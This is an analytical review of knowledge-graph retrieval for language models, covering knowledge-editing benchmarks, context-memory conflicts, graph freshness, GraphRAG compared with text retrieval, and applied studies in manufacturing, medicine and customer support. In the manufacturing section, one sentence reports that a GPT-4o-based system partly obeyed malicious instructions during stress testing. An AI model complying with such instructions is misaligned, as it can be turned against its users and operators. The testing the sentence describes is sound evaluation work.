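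Many of the invented changes contradict one another, which makes the drop to 49.0% less worrying. An edit for one question might move a company to France while an edit for another moves it to Japan. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 listed answers become wrong when all the edits apply together. A system that followed every edit would therefore match the listed answers on only 2,002 questions, or about 67%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, GMeLLo scored 66.4%, almost exactly that score, although some of its matches may come from edits that it missed.

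A later system, CAPE-KG, scored about 79% on the same 3,000 questions with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. It did this by keeping each question's edits in a separate layer on top of the main graph, so that edits for other questions can't interfere (Deng, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering*). That could suit an analyst exploring "what if" scenarios. But everyone who asks who PayPal's chief executive is should get the same answer, so the result doesn't show that a shared graph can handle thousands of conflicting edits.

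CAPE-KG also provides evidence about why a correct edit may have no effect. An earlier system, KEDKG, often has the language model answer from memory when it can't confidently match a question to the graph. CAPE-KG checks whether the question concerns an edited fact and, if so, gives the model the edit anyway. When Deng and colleagues disabled their retrieval module, which includes this check, the edits were still in the graph but the system no longer used them reliably, and accuracy with one question's edits fell from 79.8% to 53.3%.

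Small models can also learn to use edits in their prompts better. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) trains a model with 7 billion weights to decide which edits matter before applying them. The model scored 90.2% on the invented changes and lost at most 6.3% when the prompt also contained four irrelevant facts.

None of these scores would drop if a system also changed answers it should have left alone, because *MQuAKE* contains only questions whose answers should change.

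### When the graph contradicts the model's memory

If the model writes the final answer, the new triple may have to compete with what the model learned in training. Canedo's experiment with swapped triples couldn't test this, because the replacements were mostly irrelevant to the question. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, instead gave five models a sentence that contradicted the correct answer, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table lists how often each model followed the sentence, in percent:

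| Model | Sentence before the question | Sentence after the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

Instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models did so every time. A developer who trusts the graph should therefore include this instruction in the prompt, but the model will then repeat the graph's mistakes.

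Whether the model answered before or after seeing the triple also mattered. If a user asks who runs PayPal and the model answers "Chriss" before any search, a triple that appears later in the conversation may have less influence. MeLLo is designed to have the model answer before it sees the edit.

Models also stuck to well-known facts more often than to obscure ones. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its own answer, it followed the contradicting sentence in 95.3% of cases about obscure subjects but only 71.7% of cases about popular ones. A model may therefore be less likely to accept news of a leadership change at a famous company than at a small one.

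These rates are much more favourable to updating than those of Fouilhé and colleagues, whose 31 models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time. They may be too favourable, because without the added sentence the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. For many questions, then, there was no firm, correct memory to override. The added sentences were also false and mostly concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film.

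It is hard to predict how real changes would differ. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that models answer from memory more often when the supplied text is implausible, and the appointment of a new chief executive is quite plausible. Even so, GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points in that study when a passage it was supposed to use contradicted its memory. A keynote lecture, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), reports that supplied text influenced models least on facts that people dispute or that change over time, and updates nearly always concern facts that change.

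Walters and colleagues have the most direct evidence on real changes. They chose 50 athletes who had moved clubs in 2026 and asked models whether each still played for the old one. When gemma-4-31b, an open Google model, had to search, it wrongly answered yes 14 times. It never did so when the athlete's current Wikipedia page was already in its prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the errors fell from 11 in 47 to 1 in 50. The smallest model, qwen3-8b, still made 8 errors in 49, down from 16.

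Walters and colleagues examined the remaining failures by estimating how strongly each layer favoured each club. Their prompt included the current page but also stated the old club as a fact. In qwen3-8b's failures, the new club led for several layers before the old one overtook it near the end. The new information had influenced the model's calculations, but not enough to determine the answer.

When a model receives both old and new information, its existing knowledge can help it choose between them. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from before and after the Vietnamese reform. Small models that had no knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 5% for five models that had it. Those five also differed from the small models in size or developer, so knowledge of the reform may not be the only reason for the gap. If a graph supplies only the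 current triple, the model doesn't have to make this choice.

### Getting the change into the graph

The discussion so far has assumed that someone supplies the new fact. In practice, a person or program first has to notice that PayPal has a new chief executive. *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into extracting facts from sources, merging them with the existing graph, and then updating and checking the result.

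Given the sentence "PayPal has hired the former HP boss Enrique Lores to replace Chriss," an extraction program has to work out that Lores will run PayPal and no longer runs HP. It must then match "Chriss" to the right person in the graph and the description of the job to the relation "chief executive". KEDKG does this by linking names to Wikidata, which lists alternative names, so that "U.S." and "United States" become one entity.

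Small error rates compound over these steps. If a program found the right entities 97% of the time, the right relation 95% and the right graph entries 97%, and the errors were independent, only about 89% of its triples would be correct. Google did not reach the 99% accuracy it wanted from Knowledge Vault.

Matching questions to the graph is just as important. In *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained two small models for their system, KEDKG, one to identify the entity a question is about and one to identify the relation. Both scored above 99% on validation data. When a general measure of text similarity replaced the relation model, KEDKG's accuracy with only one question's edits applied fell from 66.8% to 20.0%.

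KEDKG settles contradictions by having a program delete any stored triple with the same subject and relation as a new one. This works for PayPal's chief executive and for later changes to the same fact. With all the edits in the graph, removing this rule lowered accuracy on the invented changes from 48.3% to 41.1%.

But the rule assumes that each relation has only one correct value. Lores also studied at ESADE, a business school, so adding that fact would delete the triple about Valencia. The rule can also leave an old fact behind if the graph stores it in both directions. Lu and colleagues, for example, extract two triples from a sentence about a book's author, one in each direction. If the graph also contained (Alex Chriss, leads, PayPal), the new triple about PayPal would not remove it, because the old triple's subject is Chriss, and a question about what Chriss does now would still get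 the old answer.

A program can look for such problems with SHACL, W3C's language for rules that a graph must satisfy, which Publio and Labra Gayo use in their work on explaining errors in graphs. This rule, with the prefixes left out, allows each company at most one chief executive:

```
ex:CompanyShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Company ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:chiefExecutive ;
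    sh:maxCount 1
  ] .
```

If an editor adds Lores and forgets to remove Chriss, the check reports a violation but doesn't identify which of the two is current. It would also flag a correct entry for a company with two chief executives, as Netflix has had. A graph that still named only Chriss would pass, because it breaks no rule.

### How old the facts in a graph can be

Changing a triple in a database is quick, but years can pass before anyone does it. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022) observes that people often create a Wikidata entry in a single burst of work and then leave it untouched for months or years. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) checked test questions drawn from Wikidata's less popular entries and found that about 75% of the questions about company headquarters had outdated answers. Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, for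 example, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019.

The questions covered mainly obscure subjects, so 75% is not an estimate for Wikidata as a whole. Still, the figure is a serious problem for the argument that graphs keep language models up to date. A model trained on recent news might know that Roku is in San Jose, and a system that always prefers the graph would then replace that correct answer with an outdated one.

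A recently edited fact isn't necessarily current. Someone who changes Einstein's country of birth from the United States to Germany is correcting a mistake, and someone who adds a missing university may be recording an event from decades ago. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* tries to separate real changes from late additions, partly by looking for bulk edits.

New edits can also be wrong. *WiDiff* (2026) presents a tool that extracts Wikidata's complete edit history, and it counts an edit as reverted if a later one restores the earlier value within four weeks. A cautious company could wait four weeks before accepting any change from Wikidata, which would filter out many mistakes and some vandalism. But until almost the end of March, its users would still have heard that Chriss was in charge, even if a volunteer had updated the entry on Lores's first day.

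### Dated facts and agents' memory

Instead of deleting Chriss, an editor can record when each statement was true:

- (PayPal, chief executive, Alex Chriss), from 2023 to 2026
- (PayPal, chief executive, Enrique Lores), from 1 March 2026

For a question about time t, the program returns the triples that start on or before t and, if they have an end date, end after t. It can then use the same graph to answer who runs PayPal today and who ran it in 2024. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) uses such dates from Wikidata to find facts that changed after a model's training cutoff. It sorts the claims about a subject by start date and checks whether the value changes after the cutoff.

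Dates also prevent a mistake that KEDKG's rule allows. Suppose a program reads about Lores in March and then, in April, processes a backlog of articles from 2024. If the latest triple to arrive always replaces the earlier one, the graph will name Chriss again. To avoid this, the program has to compare the dates when the facts were true rather than the dates when it read them. Storing both helps, because the date of reading shows which facts the system had when it gave an earlier answer.

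The same problem arises for AI agents that store facts about their users, since people change jobs, addresses and preferences. Zep, a memory service for agents, builds a graph from conversations and records both kinds of date. If a user who used to work at PayPal mentions a new employer, a language model compares the new fact with related ones in the graph. If the model detects the contradiction, Zep gives the old fact an end date but keeps it, so that the agent can still answer questions about the user's previous job. If the model misses it, the graph will contain two current employers.

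### Deleting a fact

An editor should give a fact an end date if it used to be true. If a statement was never true, an end date would wrongly suggest that it once was, so the editor should delete it or mark it as an error. A person may also have the right to have private information erased, and keeping a dated copy would not erase it.

Erasing a triple from the current graph may not be enough, because copies survive elsewhere. *WiDiff* uses historical copies of Wikidata that anyone can download, and a program that can list every edit can also recover many removed values. A company that wants to erase a fact from its graph would also have to search its backups, logs and stored answers, and the documents from which a program might extract the triple again.

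In systems that fall back on the language model, a deletion can bring back an older answer. Suppose the company removes the triple about Lores because it doubts the source, without restoring the one about Chriss. GMeLLo's query would find no chief executive, and the system would use the model's answer, which could well be "Chriss". To prevent this, the graph needs an explicit record that the answer is unknown or withheld, and the program has to stop when it finds that record instead of querying the model.

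## Whether a graph does better than text retrieval

Keeping a graph current takes enough work that a company might ask whether it could just search its documents instead. A fair test would use the same questions, language model, source material and budget for both methods and change only the form of the retrieved knowledge. Given a thousand news articles, for example, one system would retrieve passages and the other would retrieve triples extracted from the articles. The same model would write both answers from prompts of equal length.

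Few experiments meet all of these conditions. The budgets often differ, because building a graph takes a lot of computation before anyone asks a question, and many graph systems then put much more text in the prompt. With curated graphs, the source material differs too. Wikidata and a set of news articles contain different facts, so comparing them would partly measure which one better covers the questions. Most comparative studies avoid this by having a program build the graph from the same documents that text retrieval searches, as Microsoft's GraphRAG does.

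### How Microsoft's GraphRAG works

Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, present GraphRAG as a way to answer questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. Ordinary text retrieval handles these badly because no small set of passages contains the answer. GraphRAG works like this:

1. A program splits the documents into chunks, of 600 tokens in the paper's experiments.
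2. A language model reads each chunk and lists the entities and relationships in it, with a short description of each. From a passage about the chipmaker NeoChip, it extracts NeoChip, the firm Quantum Systems, and the fact that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip.
3. The program merges entities that have exactly the same name. If a relationship appears in several chunks, it becomes one link with a higher weight, and the model summarises the descriptions.
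4. An algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected entities, and then divides these into smaller ones.
5. The model writes a report on each community. Reports on large communities can draw on the reports for the smaller ones inside them.
6. When a user asks a question, the program sorts the reports into random batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program drops the zeros, and the model combines the most helpful partial answers into a final one.

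The first five steps happen once, before anyone asks a question. The last step is called global search. GraphRAG also has a local search, which finds the entities that best match the question and retrieves their descriptions, their relationships and the reports on the small communities they belong to.

*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes graphs that index text, as GraphRAG's does, from graphs that hold the knowledge themselves. Khan and colleagues also treat curated graphs separately. A Wikidata triple may also have a reference supplied by an editor, whereas a model extracts GraphRAG's relationships from chunks of text. Tests of GraphRAG therefore provide little evidence about what a curated graph would add.

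### Single facts and linked facts

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* comes closest to the fair comparison. The researchers split the documents into chunks of about the same size for every system, saved what each one retrieved, and had the same Llama 3.1 model write the answers. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs. They used Natural Questions, whose questions mostly need one fact, HotpotQA, whose questions link facts from different Wikipedia articles, and MultiHop-RAG, which has questions about news articles. These are the scores with the 8-billion-weight model:

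| What the system retrieved | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

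HippoRAG2 uses a graph of entities to decide which passages to retrieve, but the model still reads the original text. HippoRAG2 and GraphRAG's local search did slightly better than text retrieval on questions that link several facts and slightly worse on questions about a single fact. Bare triples did badly on everything, largely because the extraction missed so much that only about 65% of the answers to Natural Questions and HotpotQA appeared as entities in the graphs.

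*TRIAGE* (2026) warns that when a model answers from memory, a failed search can look successful. This may have happened here. On Natural Questions, local search retrieved the correct answer for only 42.2% of the questions, yet its F1 was 63.0. Either the model supplied many of the answers from memory, or the paper's retrieval figures for local and global search are swapped. A swap would explain why global search had a lower F1 despite retrieving the correct answer for 83.3% of the questions.

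Local search also put far more text in the prompt: 9,770 tokens per question on MultiHop-RAG, compared with 3,631 for text retrieval. In an appendix, the researchers gave text retrieval enough extra passages to match. With the 70-billion-weight Llama model, the accuracy by type of question was:

| System | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, usual amount | 94.9 | 56.3 | 25.7 | 91.4 | 65.8 |
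| Text, as many tokens as the graph | 96.0 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 88.7 | 71.0 |
| Graph built by GPT-4o-mini | 92.0 | 60.2 | 49.1 | 88.7 | 71.2 |
| Graph built by GPT-4o | 93.6 | 66.6 | 58.5 | 81.1 | 75.1 |

Inference questions require the model to identify something from clues in several articles, and temporal questions are about the order of events. On unanswerable questions, the model should reply that it doesn't have enough information.

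When both prompts had the same number of tokens, the graph's overall lead fell from 5.4 points to 0.2, so nearly all of the lead had come from its longer prompt. The graph still led by about five points on temporal questions, but text retrieval led by four on inference questions. Both types need several linked facts, so whether a question has more than one hop doesn't determine which method suits it.

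The graph that GPT-4o built did better, at 75.1, but it may have supplied more text, since the researchers matched token counts only for the cheaper graph. The improvement also disappeared when the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers (68.7, against 69.0 with the cheaper graph).

*When to use Graphs in RAG* introduces GraphRAG-Bench, a benchmark of 4,076 questions about old novels and cancer treatment guidelines. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. The scores below combine factual agreement with a reference answer and similarity in meaning, so they are not simply the percentage of correct answers:

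| Collection and question type | Text | HippoRAG2 | Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, single facts | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 |
| Novels, linked facts | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 |
| Novels, summaries | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| Guidelines, single facts | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Guidelines, linked facts | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Guidelines, summaries | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |

The comparison between text retrieval and HippoRAG2 is reasonably fair because their prompts were about the same length, roughly 900 and 1,000 tokens. HippoRAG2's lead of more than 10 points on linked facts in novels is the best evidence here that a graph can help by itself, but its lead on the guidelines was only about three points. Microsoft's GraphRAG did much worse than text retrieval on the guidelines, despite using nearly 40,000 tokens per question.

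The questions may favour graphs, though. To write them, the researchers extracted a graph from each collection and had a language model turn chains of triples into questions. Each question about linked facts in novels had to require at least three triples. The questions were therefore unlikely to cover details that the extraction missed, even those a reader of the novel would consider important.

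The paper also claims that text retrieval gets worse as the collection grows, and reports that its score on linked facts fell from 58.6 on a collection the size of one novel to 43.2 on one 20 times larger. But the text retrieval scores listed for the small collection are identical to those for the medical guidelines in the main results, which looks like a copying error. The main results give 42.9 for the novels, and with that figure there is no decline.

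### Summaries of a whole collection

Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on about a million tokens of podcast transcripts and 1.7 million tokens of news articles, asking 125 broad questions about each. A language model compared the answers in pairs. In 72% to 83% of comparisons with ordinary text retrieval, it judged the answers from GraphRAG's global search and from a similar method without a graph more comprehensive. It also usually found them more diverse, though less direct.

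The method without a graph works like the last step of GraphRAG, but the model reads batches of the original text instead of the community reports. The judge slightly preferred most levels of GraphRAG to this method, with win rates for comprehensiveness of up to 64%. Edge and colleagues then counted the factual claims in the answers, which doesn't show whether the claims are true. GraphRAG's answers about news averaged 32 to 34 claims, depending on the level of the reports, compared with 33 without a graph and 25 with text retrieval. The difference between GraphRAG and the method without a graph was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from covering the whole collection, which doesn't require a graph.

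Model judges also have biases that can easily produce a false winner. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two sets of answers, both from LightRAG, which retrieves entities and relationships from a graph. The win rates should have been about equal, but the set shown first could lead by more than 30 points. Longer answers also had an advantage. When answers averaged about 200 tokens, an extra 25 tokens could produce a gap of more than 50 points. Even with both biases removed, five runs of another comparison did not all produce the same winner.

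Zeng and colleagues corrected for this by showing each pair in both orders, matching the lengths of the answers, allowing ties and repeating the test 25 times. LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat text retrieval in 66.7% of comparisons on agriculture textbooks. After the corrections it won 39.1%, and text retrieval did better overall. Microsoft's GraphRAG and another system, Fast-GraphRAG, still did better than text retrieval, but by less than 10 points. To match lengths, the researchers had the system with the shorter answer write a longer one, which may have made some concise answers worse.

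They also object to the questions in earlier tests, which a model wrote from rough summaries of the documents. One of the questions for a Harry Potter novel was about methods for predicting box office success, and no system could answer it from the book.

Using a newer model as the judge can also change the result. In a test on meeting summaries in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, GPT-4o rated GraphRAG's local search more comprehensive than text retrieval 97% of the time when the two outputs were shown in one order and 12% in the other. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 44% and 12%. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4o rated global search more diverse than text retrieval in 91% of comparisons, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 57%. GPT-5.4 rated global search more comprehensive just 3% of the time.

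The meeting summaries also have reference versions written by people. Text retrieval had an F1 of 6.3 for two-word phrases shared with these references, compared with 5.6 for local search and 3.2 for global search. Most of these questions concern particular people or events, so the result doesn't directly contradict Edge and colleagues, who asked broad questions. Their questions have no reference answers, so the case for GraphRAG on whole collections still rests on model judges and claim counts.

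### What the graph costs

Building a text index mostly means converting each chunk to a vector, while building a graph usually requires a language model to read every chunk. For MultiHop-RAG, the text index took 135 seconds to build, Microsoft's GraphRAG 5,560 and a simple graph of triples 7,702. GraphRAG was faster at searching, however, taking 1,249 seconds across the benchmark, compared with 1,724 for text retrieval and 14,434 for the graph of triples. Edge and colleagues needed 281 minutes to index their podcasts with GPT-4-turbo. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), Microsoft warns that indexing can be expensive.

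The number of tokens needed to index a text varies widely between graph systems. *When to use Graphs in RAG* measured this on one book of about 56,000 tokens. Microsoft's GraphRAG used 654,673 tokens, HippoRAG2 used 329,993, and KGP used the fewest, 89,215, and finished in 32 seconds.

Whether GraphRAG saves tokens depends on what it replaces. If it always needs about 12 tokens per token of source text, as it did for that book, indexing the podcasts would take roughly 12 million. Answering a question from the top-level reports then uses about 27,000 tokens, while reading all the transcripts uses about a million, so the index would save tokens overall after about 12 questions. But GraphRAG takes more tokens than ordinary text retrieval both to build and to use, since text retrieval used at most 8,000 tokens per question in the same experiment.

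*RAG vs. GraphRAG* also gives token totals for LongBench-v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. Text retrieval used 32.9 million tokens and HippoRAG2 used 220.6 million. The difference in cost is probably larger, because nearly all of the text system's tokens were only converted to vectors, which is much cheaper than processing them with a language model. HippoRAG2 put about 300 times as many tokens through a language model. It scored higher than text retrieval on questions about several documents (40.3 against 35.1) but lower on questions about a single document (33.8 against 37.5).

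On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, HippoRAG2 used 17.4 million tokens and scored 52.5, while text retrieval used 4.9 million and scored 51.1. Most of the extra tokens were used to search the graph, so the extra use would recur with each question.

A company that uses an existing graph such as Wikidata avoids the cost of building one, but it still has to pay for searches, and someone has to keep the facts current.

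### Checking a passage or a triple

Suppose a system answers a question about who owned NeoChip and cites its source. According to the passage in Edge and colleagues' example, Quantum Systems acquired NeoChip in 2016, and NeoChip's shares rose in their first week of trading. From this, the model extracts the relationship that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded".

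The passage doesn't say when the ownership ended, and Quantum Systems could have kept most of the shares after the listing. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that extracted relationships "may not be explicitly stated in the text". A user who looked up this relationship in the graph might accept it, but could notice the gap by reading the passage. Reducing the relationship to a bare triple, (Quantum Systems, owned, NeoChip), would also lose the date.

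Merging removes more context. If two articles disagree about a takeover, a single summary of the relationship may hide the disagreement, and ten copies of one report give the link more weight than one careful article. Matching entities by exact name can also merge two people with the same name. Edge and colleagues say the opposite error, creating two nodes for one entity, usually does little harm, though, because the duplicates end up in the same community.

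Community reports are even harder to trace, because a sentence in one may depend on many relationships from many documents. GraphRAG's results were mixed when Edge and colleagues had a model judge which answers best helped readers understand a topic. Examples, quotations and citations seemed to matter most, and extraction tends to lose these.

The experiments with bare triples give a rough idea of how much is lost. Adding the source text to the triples raised F1 by 16 points on Natural Questions and almost 18 on HotpotQA, but scores stayed well below those of ordinary text retrieval. Some of the loss comes from facts the extraction missed, and the experiment doesn't separate this from lost context.

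Triples have the advantage of being short, and a path of triples shows how two facts connect, while a reader with two long passages has to find the connection. A system can also store a link from each extracted statement to its source, as Hierarchical Lexical Graph does. No experiment seems to have tested the practical question of whether people catch more errors with passages or with triples.

### Combining text and graphs

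Text and graph retrieval often succeed on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, the smaller Llama model answered 13.6% of the questions correctly only with GraphRAG's local search and 11.6% only with text retrieval. A program that always chose the right method would therefore score about 80.6%, compared with 67.0% for text retrieval alone.

The researchers tried two ways to exploit this. In the first, a language model classifies each question as factual or as needing reasoning, then sends it to text or graph retrieval. With the larger Llama model, this improved on the better single method by only 1.1%. In the second, the system runs both searches and puts all the results in the prompt, which improved on the better single method by 6.4%. But this also makes the prompt longer, and extra passages alone had already raised text retrieval's accuracy by about five points. For summaries, combining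 the results was generally no better than using text alone.

HippoRAG2 is also a hybrid, since it searches with a graph but gives the model ordinary passages. This avoids much of the loss of context, and may be why it did better than systems that supply only triples.

*Is GraphRAG Needed?* compares nine designs on collections that contain both text and structured data, including some that already have a graph. It finds that retrieving more material doesn't improve the answers in proportion, so a test that scores only retrieval can exaggerate the benefit of a complex system. Its method for managing the retrieved material cut token use by 19% to 53%.

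### Stronger models, longer inputs and agents

In the one direct test of model size, the graph's average lead over text retrieval grew with larger models, though one might expect it to shrink as models get better at connecting facts by themselves. *When to use Graphs in RAG* compares HippoRAG2 with text retrieval on the medical guidelines, using Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The graph's average lead was 1.0, 4.7 and 4.8 points, respectively. On linked facts, it rose from 5.9 points to 10.7 and then fell to 6.6. Perhaps a model needs a certain level of ability to use the graph, but all three models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the trend may not continue.

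Agents that search text repeatedly come closer to matching graphs, but *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* found that graphs still did better on complex multi-hop questions. The study compared a text index with five graph-based indexes, using some agents that were only given instructions and others trained to search through reinforcement learning. The gap between text and graphs narrowed most for the trained agents. Building a graph for the remaining advantage is only worthwhile if it will be used to answer enough questions.

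Another alternative is to skip retrieval and have the model read everything. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes how the evidence changed. In an early study, a Llama 2 model that could read 4,000 tokens did as well with retrieval as a 16,000-token version did with the full document. Later, GPT-4 with a 32,000-token limit did better on several benchmarks when it read whole documents, at a much higher cost. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes a compromise in which a system retrieves passages first and reads the full text only when needed.

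Edge and colleagues limited each prompt to 8,000 tokens in their original experiment. Many current models accept about a million, so nearly all of the podcast transcripts would now fit in a single prompt. No one seems to have published a comparison of GraphRAG with a current model given the whole collection, and Khan and colleagues list combining long inputs with graph retrieval as an open problem.

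There seems to be no such comparison with web search either, since Walters and colleagues didn't include a graph in their test of GPT-5.6 Luna. A fair test would be difficult because the web contains far more than any one graph, and web search can't replace a graph of a company's private documents.

The controlled comparisons with published scores by question type all used models from 2024 to write the answers, such as Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5, and used GPT-5.4 only as a judge. Nobody seems to have repeated these comparisons with the leading models of late 2026. Newer models could change the results for both methods, since a better model can also build a better graph.

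## What users in medicine and industry have gained

An explanation has to help a person decide whether to act on an answer, which benchmark scores don't measure. The most direct way to test this is to show people right and wrong answers, some with evidence from the graph and some without, and count how many of the wrong ones they catch. Researchers have rarely done this. More often they have asked experts to rate the answers or asked users how they liked the system, and LinkedIn measured how much time its support staff saved.

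### Questions about a screw-placing robot

*Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for manufacturing. A robot arm places screws into holes at various angles, and several machine-learning models predict whether a placement will succeed. A knowledge graph records the tasks, datasets, models and hardware, along with explanations of the models' results, such as Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. The language model GPT-4o turns this information into answers for people who would struggle to interpret such numbers.

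The stored explanations are about the prediction models. They don't show why GPT-4o gave a particular answer, though a user could compare the answer with the stored values.

To answer a question, the system works through a loop:

1. A program gives GPT-4o the question and an outline of the kinds of entry in the graph, such as datasets and tasks. GPT-4o names the relevant kinds.
2. GPT-4o picks the entries to start from.
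3. The program returns what the graph records about those entries, and GPT-4o either requests more or replies with a stop word.
4. The program repeats the previous step until GPT-4o stops or a request brings nothing new. GPT-4o then answers from everything collected.

One question in the work of Bayer and colleagues was which tasks a certain dataset influences. The search starts at the dataset, moves to the models trained on it and ends at their task, screw placement. Bayer and colleagues chose this iterative search over generated SPARQL queries because they consider such queries a further source of error.

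Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated eight answers for each of two roles, developer and factory worker. They scored helpfulness and understandability, structure, and length on five-point scales. Most ratings were in the middle or upper part of the scale, and participants disagreed more about the answers for workers. They wanted short summaries first and found some of the detail unnecessary.

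These ratings are weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers had already checked that the answers were correct, so the raters had no errors to catch. The raters also had no other system's answers for comparison. The abstract lists accuracy among the measures, but the paper gives no accuracy figure. Nobody in the study made a manufacturing decision.

Bayer and colleagues also tested the system with 24 awkward questions. It usually corrected false premises, but it offered help with actions it couldn't perform and partly obeyed some malicious instructions. When asked "What task is easier?", it chose picking up screws over placing them, partly because the graph linked no models to picking. Those models could be missing because nobody had built or recorded any.

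The paper says that being able to use new data without retraining the language model is essential in manufacturing. Bayer and colleagues cite their system's design and earlier research on retrieval as evidence that it can do this, but they didn't test it by changing the graph and repeating a question. Adding a dataset would probably cause little trouble, since GPT-4o reads the graph's entries when it receives a question. Retraining one of the prediction models would be harder to handle, because its stored Shapley values would describe the old version until someone recomputed them.

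### Medical answers that experts graded

A medical study from November 2026 did include a comparison, but in a very narrow field, Chinese patent medicines (ready-made traditional remedies) for children with influenza. In *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divided 142 publications into 1,294 passages. A language model, DeepSeek-Flash, extracted facts from the passages, and people checked them against the text. The graph has 3,211 nodes and 19,671 relationships, with links back to the passages. If two publications give different doses, the graph keeps both with their sources.

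When a user asks a question, DeepSeek-Flash identifies its type and the symptoms and medicines it mentions. A program then fills in a prewritten query, so the model never has to write one. The model writes the answer from the results and is instructed to add nothing from memory and to state when the evidence is insufficient.

The researchers put 80 questions to this system and to DeepSeek-Flash alone. Three specialists in traditional Chinese paediatrics graded the answers without being told which system had written them:

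| Measure | Model alone | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 5 | 2.02 | 3.05 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 2.42 | 3.11 |
| Answers with unsupported statements | 11 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

The system with the graph did clearly better, but 3.05 out of 5 is a modest score for questions about its own sources. The team wrote the questions from the evidence in the graph, and 20 of them were about provenance, which a model without the documents could hardly answer. The study didn't separate the effect of the graph from that of the instruction to stay within the evidence. It also didn't test text retrieval on the same 142 publications, so it doesn't show that a graph was necessary. The grades measure agreement with the publications, not whether the remedies work.

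Five physicians then tried the system for 10 to 15 minutes and gave it an average usability score of 96.5 out of 100. Four reported finding both the publication and the passage behind an answer, and the fifth reported finding only the publication. The researchers didn't verify these reports or test whether the physicians could spot a wrong answer. The researchers also designed a procedure for updating the graph that keeps replaced facts but marks them as inactive, but they haven't tested it.

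*Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) found that good evidence can accompany a wrong diagnosis. Its system combines a diagnostic classifier with graph retrieval and a language model. Another language model rated 96 of the system's outputs. The average rating for grounding in evidence was 3.60 out of 5 when the classifier was right and 3.63 when it was wrong. The classifier was wrong in only eight cases, so the comparison is rough, but a doctor relying on the quality of the evidence would have had no warning of the errors. The ratings for the diagnoses themselves were lower in those eight cases, averaging 3.13 compared with 4.15.

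Automated judges are unreliable in medicine. *CLExEval* (2026) tested several on clinical answers that people had confirmed to be wrong, and one judge approved every answer for which it returned a valid score. The paper also concludes from 5,600 expert annotations that fluent clinical explanations can stay persuasive as the diagnoses become less precise.

A graph can also help check an answer after a model has written it. In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), scores from a graph-based checker correlated at 0.696 with the grades of 20 UK clinicians. That is high enough for the scores to help reviewers decide which answers to review first, but too low for the scores to replace the review.

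### Faster support at LinkedIn

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graphs for Customer Service Question Answering* (2024) reports the clearest operational result, obtained with the models of that time, from a system for LinkedIn's support staff. Ordinary retrieval treats old support tickets as plain text. LinkedIn's graph preserves the links between related tickets and the structure within each one, such as which part describes the problem and which the solution.

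LinkedIn randomly divided its staff into a group that used the system and one that didn't. The median time to resolve an issue was five hours with the system and seven without, a reduction of about 29%. Because the division was random, the system probably caused the difference. But the other group worked manually, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the graph. A language model that searched the same tickets as text might have saved just as much time. Resolution times also don't show whether the staff noticed when the system was wrong.

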